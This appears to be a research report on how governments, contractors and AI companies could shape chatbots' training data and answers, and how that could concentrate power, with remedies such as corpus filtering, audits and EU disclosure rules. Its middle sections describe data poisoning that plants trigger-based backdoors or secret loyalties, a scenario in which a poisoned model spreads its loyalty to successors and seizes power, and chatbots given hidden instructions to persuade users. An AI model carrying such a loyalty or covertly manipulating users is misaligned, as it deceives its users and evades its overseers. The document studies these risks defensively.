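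Their description fits the models they mainly studied, which date from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't cover every attempt to influence models since then. Clock Tower X signed its contract in August 2025, before their article appeared in *Nature*, so Israel's government didn't need that discovery to see an opportunity. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that accurate information in AI systems was critical because of "how these systems now shape public understanding," so the popularity of chatbots may be enough to motivate such attempts.

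Publishing the finding also helps developers, who can now look for official wording in their training data and compare their models' answers across languages. It isn't clear whether governments or developers will make more use of the finding. No study has shown a government changing its domestic media to influence AI systems.

A government that deliberately tried to influence AI systems would have advantages that contractors lack. Clock Tower X had to build new websites and get them noticed. A state that already tells its newspapers what to print could keep their articles free, make the pages easy to crawl and repeat the same phrases across many outlets. Much of this already happens without any aim of influencing AI. A shift to deliberate influence might be almost impossible to detect, because the same articles would still serve the newspapers' real readers.

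## From influence over answers to concentrated power

A government or company that slants chatbots' answers still has to turn that influence into power nobody else can check. Most writing on AI and concentrated power is about a more direct danger, in which AI systems replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Control over what models read plays a smaller part in that danger.

### Coups, wealth and confusion

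Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI systems more capable than top human experts could replace them. Leaders might make the systems loyal to themselves, openly or in secret, or keep the best ones for their own use in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. A very small group could then stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

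Influence over what people read matters in some of these scenarios. Davidson and colleagues expect loyal AI systems in government to make censorship and propaganda easier, which could help an elected leader take over the state gradually. But a group that controls an army of autonomous weapons doesn't need to persuade the public. The scenarios require far more capable AI than existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and most require armies and governments to have deployed it.

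Information has a larger role in Hadshar's later profile. She describes three developments that could together concentrate power: power grabs, extreme wealth and epistemic interference. Extreme wealth could contribute if, for example, a government got most of its taxes from AI companies and so had less reason to serve its citizens. Epistemic interference could keep people from noticing the other two in time to stop them.

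Hadshar suggests four possible causes of epistemic interference. AI companies and governments may work in secret, AI may advance too fast for people to follow, AI advisers may be biased, and powerful groups may use AI to run persuasion campaigns. Of these, biased advice is closest to input control. Developers could deliberately train a model to favor their own interests, or skew it that way without thinking about it.

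Hadshar doubts that epistemic interference alone would lead to extreme concentration of power. But in *New 80k problem profile*, she wrote that such interference might have an early point of no return. A society that can no longer make sense of events would probably lose every other contest too.

These arguments are mostly about future systems. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI never advanced beyond its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in history. Her profile also gives reasons why power might stay distributed, including that AI's most important abilities may level off and that voters and the media may successfully defend their existing power. The slant in today's models is therefore evidence of how one part of these scenarios could begin, but not of how far it would go.

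### Markets that reward whoever can use the most information

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make an economic argument that doesn't depend on anyone being misled. A newspaper investigation may be expensive to produce, but a copy costs almost nothing, and competition pushes the price of a good toward the cost of making one more unit. Producers have still earned money because of copyright, secrecy and the effort it takes to find what is useful in a mass of text.

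AI greatly reduces that effort. Once everyone can extract the same insight from public information, most of the profit goes to those with enough capital to act on it, for example by manufacturing a new invention. They can invest the profit and take a larger share the next time. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme outcome a "capital singularity," in which very few actors, or even just one, hold financial, informational and market power. If they are right, publishing information freely doesn't spread power evenly, because the richest companies can do the most with it.

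The argument is theoretical, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that it has been an open question whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns. The licensing deals between publishers and AI companies also show that text can sell for well above zero, though so far mainly for the largest publishers.

One proposal is for journalists, researchers and other producers to bargain collectively. Trusted organizations would hold the rights to many people's work and negotiate with AI companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Producers would have more leverage together, because a developer that can easily do without one newspaper would struggle to do without the work of a whole profession.

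They see antitrust law as the main obstacle, since competitors who agree on terms may look like a cartel. They want regulators to declare such bargaining legal, but concede in a footnote that it could go too far and create unhealthy "labor cartel" conditions. They also consider two rival remedies. Regulation could restrict AI companies directly, but they think the companies have too much political influence for this to be enough. Freely available models could spread the benefits, but these may lag behind the best models, and profiting from any model still takes capital.

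Collective bargaining has another problem that they don't discuss. Producers can bargain only if they can credibly threaten to withhold their text. State media would have little reason to withhold theirs, so a long dispute would worsen the imbalance that publishers' opt-outs have already created. An organization that held the rights to most journalism in a language would also have a great deal of control over inputs itself.

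### Secret loyalties

Someone who can tamper with a model's training data might try to give the model a hidden aim as well as slant its answers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors, users or others affected. The actor could be a state, a company or a single executive.

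A model with such a loyalty might act on it only after seeing a particular password, or look for opportunities in every conversation. It might take one fixed action or use its own judgment about what would help the actor most. ChatGPT's more favorable answers about China in Chinese don't fit the definition, because the difference seems unintentional. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions resemble a secret loyalty more closely, but xAI said it had not intended them.

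Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) explains how a secret loyalty could lead to a seizure of power. An attacker, such as an employee or a foreign government's hackers, poisons the training data of a model that later does nearly all of its company's AI research. The model then tampers with the development of its successors to give them the same loyalty. Eventually all of the company's AI systems have this loyalty, and they seize power for the attacker.

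Forethought thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research. In January 2026 it thought audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. But researchers have since built models with secret loyalties for study, and these can be hard to detect, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

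Control over web pages alone would probably not be enough to create the more dangerous kinds of secret loyalty. About 250 documents can teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but a broad loyalty would have to guide the model's judgment in situations the attacker didn't foresee. The research agenda leaves open whether anyone can build such a model with current methods. People inside an AI company have much better access to its data and training, and Davidson and colleagues think that leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk. The main danger of secret loyalties therefore comes from those who control the model.

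### Reliance on a few models

Slanted answers have more influence if many people and institutions rely on a few models that learned from the same text. Institutions have started to rely on them. According to the research agenda, the leading models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, help choose military targets and automate research in national laboratories. These uses don't show how often a model's answer determines a decision, but an error in a widely used model could affect many offices at once.

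The models also seem to share many sources, judging by the similar political content of open corpora and the tilt on China that commercial models have in common. Competition between companies protects users less when their models learned from the same pages. Suppose two chatbots each give a slanted answer to some question 20 percent of the time. If their slants are unrelated, someone who asks both gets two slanted answers 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both learned the slant from the same text, the figure could be as high as 20 percent. Asking a second chatbot therefore works well against changes like those made to Grok's prompt, but poorly when most of the text on a subject is slanted.

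Secret loyalties are easier to check for in this respect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* points out that different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so one company's model can help check another's.

People can use chatbots widely without relying on them for politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of conversations.

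### Experiments on persuasion

Chatbots can change people's opinions in experiments. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

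Conversations with a model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than 1 point.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues warn that powerful actors with exclusive access to the best post-training methods could use them to influence opinion and concentrate their power further. But they also made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Many groups could afford to do the same, including those that oppose whoever is in power.

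Voters can be harder to persuade in real elections. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100 in the American trials. About a third of the effects lasted more than a month.

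The models also make more inaccurate claims for one side than for the other, even when instructed to be truthful. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai) suggests that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". If so, whoever influences the training text could influence which side gets the more accurate arguments.

In these experiments, unlike in ordinary use, the models had instructions to persuade, and participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew it, according to Nature Asia (2025). Someone who controls only a model's inputs can't give it such instructions and has to rely on the slant of its ordinary answers.

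*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to this situation. In it, 1,912 Americans read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote without instructions to favor either side. Afterward, the opinions of GPT-4o's readers on related issues averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia's readers.

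That is a difference of 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). When Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o write with a liberal slant, the difference doubled to 0.28. The effect without that instruction is small, comes from only two events, and was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. It still shows that a model can shift opinions when nobody is trying to persuade anyone and every statement is accurate.

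Karell said in *AI's hidden bias*, published by AlphaGalileo, that such effects could compound if someone uses chatbots often. Velez and colleagues ran the best test of repeated exposure so far and found no clear sign of compounding.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service and recruited American registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's opinion.

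| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Increase in users' rating of the chatbot as trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen a subject linked to work and money and later added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. Even people who saw the arguments changed their opinions much less than those in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than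 a whole discussion.

The hidden instructions also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator, because people in that group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that used more forceful instructions might persuade more people, but it would be easier to catch.

If an outsider slants a model through text it learns from the web, the slant affects answers only when users ask about the subject, so it has even fewer opportunities to influence them than the hidden instructions did. But those users want an answer and may give it more attention than an aside about basic income. In another part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably. These conversations moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. Velez and colleagues did not test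 a chatbot that draws on biased sources, but they think this could have a larger effect than their hidden instructions.

It is also unclear whether warnings would protect people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when the researchers first warned people that its training data favored the opposing party's sources. But warnings did not help in an experiment on biased AI writing assistants, summarized in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Participants' opinions moved toward the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice its bias.

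One possible explanation is that people discount an opponent's arguments more readily than sentences they have accepted into their own writing. This would matter for the many people who ask ChatGPT in Chinese for help with political essays and documents.

### An illustration with a close vote

A rough calculation shows how these results might add up:

people who change sides = users × share who ask × share of answers slanted × share persuaded

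Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on immigration, and 10 million of its voters use chatbots. Each has ten conversations a week for eight weeks, or 80 in all. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, 0.3 percent of conversations were about immigration. If the subject came up equally often for everyone, about 21 percent of users (1 − 0.997⁸⁰) would ask about it at least once. The real share would be lower, because some people ask about politics repeatedly and others never do. The illustration uses 20 percent and assumes half of the answers lean toward the same side.

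For the share persuaded, the hidden instructions changed support by 1 percentage point across everyone assigned to them. They increased the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by about 51 points, so roughly 2 percent of those reached changed sides (1 / 0.51). The result is

10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 20,000

Each person who changes sides shifts the margin by two votes. If 20 million people vote, the margin changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If slanted answers were instead as persuasive as the open conversation, 21 percent, or 210,000 people, would change sides, and the margin would change by 2.1 points.

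The calculation depends most on the share persuaded, its least certain number. The field experiment's estimate of 1 point is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the upper end of its range would more than triple the result. The calculation also assumes that no other slant pushes voters the opposite way. Even so, an effect of this size would decide only very close votes, and winning one referendum would not by itself give anyone power that nobody can remove.

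### From changed beliefs to weaker checks

None of these experiments tested whether changed opinions weaken the courts, elections or officials that limit a leader's power. Small average effects on the public could matter little to whether those limits hold, because some of them depend on only a few people. A judge, general or party official who relies on biased advice may have far more influence than 20,000 voters.

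Hadshar illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, in the 2030s. A president wants to block the company's merger with a rival. The council that oversees American AI runs its economic models on Apex's systems, and these predict economic collapse if the merger fails. The proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are told that it serves the national interest. In the interview, Hadshar also imagines political parties using biased AI systems to choose candidates, leaving voters with only candidates who approve of the technology companies.

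In both examples the company influences the decision through its own systems. An outsider could try to influence the same officials through web pages, but would have much less control over which question the officials asked and what answer they got. Officials also have other advisers, at least for now. The examples illustrate the mechanism but aren't evidence that it has happened.

Propaganda can also work without changing anyone's opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues studied 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). In their second experiment, people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after a chatbot urged them to. The effect was strongest among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who did not. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were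 not the ones that produced the most signatures.

A leader could therefore gain by getting existing supporters to act while opponents stay at home. Chatbots that refuse to help citizens organize, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found Chinese models often do, could keep opponents at home without changing what anyone believes about the government. Confusion could also keep them there, because people who can't tell which account of an event is true may do nothing, even if they don't believe the official one.

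This reply to the small persuasion effects also has limits. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues paid people to talk with the chatbot, and signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a strike or a coup. People also use petitions to challenge those in power, so the same technique could help keep power in check.

### Rulers who believe their own propaganda

Distorted information can harm the ruler who produced it. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*), contrary to the common assumption that it mainly strengthens dictators. For example, if a government scripts its newspapers and then asks a model trained on them what citizens think, the answer may repeat the government's script.

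Dictators could end up in informational bubbles long before AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, uses a mathematical model to explain how this happens to rational dictators. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer in the short term but makes the consequences of losing power worse. The dictator therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. AI trained on censored text could add to this problem, although a dictator might also trust an honest AI more than frightened subordinates.

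This objection casts more doubt on whether input control makes rulers effective than on whether it keeps them in power. Mao's Great Leap Forward, one of the working paper's examples, was a disastrous miscalculation, but Mao remained China's leader until his death. A misinformed ruler may lose a war or ruin an economy while citizens remain unable to remove them. The objection also applies less to a government that influences foreign chatbots, because it can keep accurate information for its own use.

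### Model-written text in later training data

The persuasive effects in the experiments faded over weeks or months, but a slant in AI systems could last longer if models are trained on one another's output. People publish what chatbots write, crawlers collect it, and developers train new models on it. Some developers also train directly on the output of competitors' models, such as DeepSeek's R1.

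A simple model shows when this would make a slant grow. Let x be the share of text on a disputed subject that favors one side. In the text that people write, this share is always h. AI systems write a fraction m of the text in each new corpus, and their text favors that side g times as often as the corpus they learned from. The share in the next corpus is then

x(next) = (1 − m)h + mgx

As long as mg is less than 1, repeating this many times brings the share to

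x = (1 − m)h / (1 − mg)

If models reproduce the views in their training text in the same proportions, then g = 1 and the share settles at h, so recycling alone doesn't make the slant worse. If models exaggerate the slant by a fifth (g = 1.2) and 10 percent of human-written text favors the side, the share settles at about 11 percent when 30 percent of the training text is AI-written, and at 50 percent when 80 percent is.

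The same formula shows how long old propaganda could last. If people stopped writing it entirely, each new corpus would keep a fraction mg of the previous share. In the first case this fraction is 36 percent, so the slant would disappear within a few generations of models. In the second case it is 96 percent, and half the slant would remain after about 17 generations.

These numbers are invented, and developers can filter AI-written text or give it less weight. But Vincent and colleagues predict that people will produce less original text if AI companies capture most of its value. That would raise m, and the slants in existing models, including unintended ones, would last longer. The governments and companies whose text was common in early training data would benefit most, although they couldn't easily change the message later.

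## Ways to limit control over a model's inputs

Developers can remove a slant most easily from the training data, before a model learns it. Further training can presumably also reverse a slant in a finished model, since it changed many of Llama 2's answers about China and could change them back. DFRLab therefore overstates the difficulty when it argues that a finished model shaped by planted text can only be fixed by retraining it completely. However, a developer has to notice a slant before it can train the model to drop it.

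### Cleaning the corpus

DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out propaganda before training. Smaller developers and open-weight developers would gain the most, because they rely more on public archives and tend to filter less. Such an audit is fairly easy, since anyone can search Common Crawl's index. DFRLab already had a list of Pravda articles from a dashboard built by the research group CheckFirst, and looked them up in the index.

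Searching by web address finds only sites that someone has already identified, so it would miss most of China's official wording, which appears mainly on unrelated sites. To find the rest, a developer has to compare the text itself with a collection of official articles, as Waight and colleagues did. Few other governments' scripts are as well documented as China's.

Filters score whole pages, so they can miss text that outsiders add to other people's pages, such as comments. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs separate comments from the main text and either discard them or filter them more strictly. Discarding them would almost entirely stop outsiders from adding text this way, but in a country where the government dictates what the press publishes, comments may be one of the few places where people disagree with the government.

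Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive crawls of a page to see what outsiders have added. The comparison needs an earlier copy of the page, which Common Crawl often won't have because it samples new addresses each month. Changing website software may work better. WordPress runs 85.2 percent of the pages with comments that they found, so requiring a login to comment by default could protect many sites at once. They did not test any of these measures, and none would affect a propagandist who owns a website.

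Weighting documents by provenance, or where they came from, could also reduce the influence of scripted news. Suppose 200 newspapers print the same government script, and 20 reporters write independent accounts that contradict it. If a model repeats each version in proportion to its share of the documents, it gives the official version 200 / 220, or 91 percent, of the time. If the developer counts all the copies as one account, the share falls to 1 / 21, or about 5 percent. If the developer counts n copies as √n accounts, the share is about 14 / 34, or 41 percent.

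It isn't obvious how to weight repeated text. Two hundred copies of a script shouldn't count as 200 independent observations, but a news agency report that 200 editors freely chose to print may deserve more weight than one they all ignored. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to know which editors had a choice.

### Balancing languages

During training, a developer could give independent sources more weight in languages where the state produces much of the text, or add translations from other languages. The evidence for this is indirect. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, Llama's answers were less favorable to the government after training on general Chinese web text than after training on scripted news, so changing the mix of training text should change the answers.

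Balanced sources don't guarantee accuracy, as Li and colleagues found when they gave models state media from every country claiming a territory. Translations can also introduce errors. Adding American medical pages, for example, would probably make models give parents in other countries the American vaccination ages even more often.

A cheaper method is to translate every question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This would hide the difference between languages that auditors look for. Suppose a model's answers about a government are 30 points too favorable in the national language and 10 points too favorable in English, because some of the slant has spread to English. An audit comparing the two languages would find a 20-point gap. With translation, the gap would be zero, but everyone would still get answers that are 10 points too favorable.

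Users who write in the national language would be better off in this example. But the model would be unchanged, so the slant could return whenever another company used it without the translation step. Translation also would not remove propaganda that the chatbot finds in a web search. And outsiders would lose one of their few ways to detect the influence without seeing the training data.

### Filtering search results

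Developers can block known propaganda sites from a chatbot's search results, and GDI proposes using a continually updated list to do this. It tested a list of 191 sites on Claude, with questions about subjects that mainstream media hardly cover. Claude's search results included listed sites for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it.

Blocking the sites made no clear difference to what Claude said. Claude agreed with the false or contested claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. With so few answers, the margin of error on the difference is about 22 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement. The list also may not help much in a data void, because blocking bad pages doesn't supply good ones and unlisted sites may carry the same claim. On well-covered subjects, better pages could replace the blocked ones, but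 chatbots seldom endorse Kremlin claims on those subjects even without blocking.

Blocking a source can also remove useful information. A user who asks what Russia's defense ministry has claimed about a village needs an answer based on what the ministry published. GDI accepts that a chatbot may cite a sanctioned site if it names the source and gives context.

Protection may also depend on which version of a model people use. A study by the think tank Demos found chatbots citing a sanctioned Russian outlet. In response, Mistral told Euronews that its raw models leave prompts and settings to users, while its ready-made agent, Vibe Work, has built-in checks. OpenAI replied that the study had tested a retired model available only to software developers. If a company puts its safeguards in its own app, other companies that build on the underlying model may not get them.

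A chatbot can include weakly sourced information and warn the user about it. When asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude said that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defense ministry. According to GDI, when Claude's answers repeated such a claim, they flagged or contradicted it 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for Mistral's, so Mistral could presumably do better. But a chatbot that judges a claim by how many websites repeat it can count the Pravda network's 150 sites as 150 independent sources, and warnings didn't protect people from biased writing assistants in the experiment described earlier.

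Reliable coverage of neglected subjects fills the data voids that *LLMs grooming or data voids?* identifies as the reason models repeat false narratives. This approach also fits Wack's finding that models rejected false narratives more often when a fact-checker had addressed them. However, someone has to pay for articles about events that never happened, and a propagandist can invent events faster than journalists can check them. The articles also have to be open to AI systems, because a fact-check on a site that blocks crawlers helps only human readers.

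### Repeated audits

An audit can show whether a remedy has worked, though it doesn't change the model itself. Greene and Shapiro built a tool that writes the questions and scores the answers automatically, so others can quickly run the same kind of test on new subjects.

They have since used the approach elsewhere. They worked with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to test models' answers about who could vote in the 2026 US election, and when, where and how. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. They are also working with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, to measure how often models repeat narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during Taiwan's election.

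The models rank differently on Kremlin propaganda depending on the measure, so an auditor who reported only one measure would in effect choose which model looked best. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions.

The choice of judge also matters. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages about Russian propaganda, and a version of Claude scored the answers, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* Claude models ranked highest. The ranking may be fair, since disinformation experts had validated the judge and Greene and Shapiro also found that Claude does well at correcting propaganda. Using judges from several companies would make the ranking more convincing.

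If auditors reuse the same questions in each audit, developers can train their models to answer them well. If auditors change the questions, it becomes hard to tell whether a better score reflects a better model or easier questions. Keeping one fixed set secret and publishing another would help with both problems. Greene and Shapiro want businesses and other organizations to fund independent audits, which would cost a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI.

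### Training summaries under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

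Developers have to fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers all stages of training, including post-training, but leaves out much that matters for input control:

| Subject | What developers must disclose | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact amount and the mix of sources |
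| Public datasets | The names of large ones, such as Common Crawl | The websites inside them |
| Pages the developer crawled | The top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | The other domains and all individual pages |
| Licensed text | Whether they bought any, and whether it was text, images or something else | The sellers and the terms |
| Filtering | How they respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | How they select data to improve the model |
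| Text the model reads when it answers | Nothing, unless the model also learns from it | Search results and system prompts |

The upper end of the middle range for text is 10,000 times its lower end. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, criticizes the use of broad ranges instead of exact sizes and proportions. The Commission justifies the ranges on the grounds that developers' methods of choosing and preparing data are trade secrets.

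The list of domains could be the most useful part. It would probably include large propaganda sites if the developer had crawled them. But a developer that gets the same pages from Common Crawl only has to name the dataset. Bertuzzi (2025) also pointed out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear at first whether the 10 percent applied to each type of media separately or to all types together.

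Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published any, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. By early August there were 39 summaries. Late in the year, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list kept by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had 80. It also named 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the researchers could find.

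The lab grades summaries on 242 points, and the best grades went mostly to small, open projects. The French company Pleias received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek V4 a D+ for both. The grades measure how well developers document their data, so a high grade doesn't mean the data is balanced.

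In August, no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most developers named Common Crawl but not which monthly crawls they had used, so researchers couldn't look up the pages. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, but describes the private data it got from partners only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts."

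The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

Publishers want more detail because they usually can't check whether a corpus contains their articles, even when they can see them in a chatbot's answers. In one case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over Gemini's use of its articles. Szpunar (2026), advising the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, but accepted that the chatbot had presumably used them to answer questions. The Commission recommends that developers tell publishers on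 request whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary.

Public summaries would also do little against secret loyalties, since nobody who planted one would list the text they used. Forethought proposes that companies guard against secret loyalties by keeping tamper-proof records of all their training data.

### Who controls the filter

Anyone who decides which sources are reliable enough for AI systems also gains some control over what those systems read. If many developers adopted the same list, it could remove an outlet from most chatbots at once, and the outlet might never find out why.

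Even careful lists depend on disputed judgments. After State Media Monitor relabeled Voice of America's parent in 2025, a blocklist based on the monitor's database would have removed even articles from years when the monitor had rated the parent independent. List-makers can also have commercial interests. In *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), NewsGuard, which sells source ratings, promotes filters that it says "completely" clean infected models.

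Governments may also pressure the people who make the lists. According to the Global Disinformation Index, the US government used an immigration policy to bar the organization's chief executive, Clare Melford, from the country, and a federal court has since stayed the policy.

Leaving the decisions to AI companies has practical advantages. They can see the whole corpus, react within days when a network moves to new addresses, and keep their filters secret from people trying to evade them. Competing companies can also make different choices. But secrecy can also hide filtering that serves a company's own interests. People could spot the clumsy change to Grok's prompt, but they might see nothing odd if a developer removed criticism of its owner from a corpus.

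Public rules would apply to every company, and people could read them and challenge them in court. But governments could abuse them, and they have more to gain than almost anyone from controlling the inputs to AI systems. China's requirement for lawful training data is a public rule, and even the milder American neutrality rules let officials suspend a model over its "ideological content." The EU's disclosure rule is harder to abuse because it doesn't require developers to prefer particular sources, but for the same reason it doesn't correct any slant.

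Another approach is to rely on several independent models and archives, so that no single filter determines what everyone reads. Comparing the models would also help researchers find out what each filter does. However, few organizations can afford to build a large model or crawl most of the web, and separate models may be trained on much of the same text. A second archive could fill gaps in Common Crawl's sample, but it couldn't collect what censors had kept off the web.

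The most promising approach is probably to let developers choose their filters but require them to disclose the results so that outsiders can check them. But as Graf and colleagues point out, people who plant text can test it against published filters. Developers could limit this by publishing how much text they removed from each domain and language while keeping the detection rules private.

### A blocklist in a small language

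A hypothetical example shows how much a filter's design can matter. Suppose a corpus has 200,000 pages in a small language, and 120,000 of them come from state outlets. That share, 60 percent, is higher than any in Li and colleagues' audit, where the highest was 17.8 percent, for Uyghur. Of the 200,000 pages, 20,000 are about politics: 16,000 from state outlets, 3,000 from other sites that repeat official wording, and 1,000 from independent writers.

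A developer could keep all pages from state outlets, block those outlets entirely, or keep all of their nonpolitical pages and a random one in 16 of their political pages.

| Filter | Pages left | Independent share of political pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 5% |
| Block state outlets | 80,000 | 25% |
| Keep one in 16 of the state's political pages | 185,000 | 20% |

The blocklist removes 60 percent of the text in the language, including weather reports, farming advice and health information. The model would probably write less well in the language and know less about the country, so it might fill the gaps with facts from elsewhere, such as American vaccination ages. Three quarters of the remaining political pages would still repeat the official wording. Removing some of the state's political pages instead raises the independent share of political pages almost as much and keeps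 92.5 percent of the text.

The milder filter requires someone to decide which pages are political. A report on a harvest or a new hospital can be ordinary news or propaganda, and few people outside the country may read the language well enough to tell which. A program could sort the pages, but it would have little text in the language to learn from, and the state would have written much of that text.

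Either filter also makes the 1,000 independent pages more influential. If most of them came from one exile group, that group would gain much of the influence the government lost. Radio Free Europe, which the US government funds, is an obvious Turkmen-language alternative to the state press. A blocklist based on State Media Monitor's 2025 labels would remove Radio Free Europe along with Turkmenistan's own state outlets.
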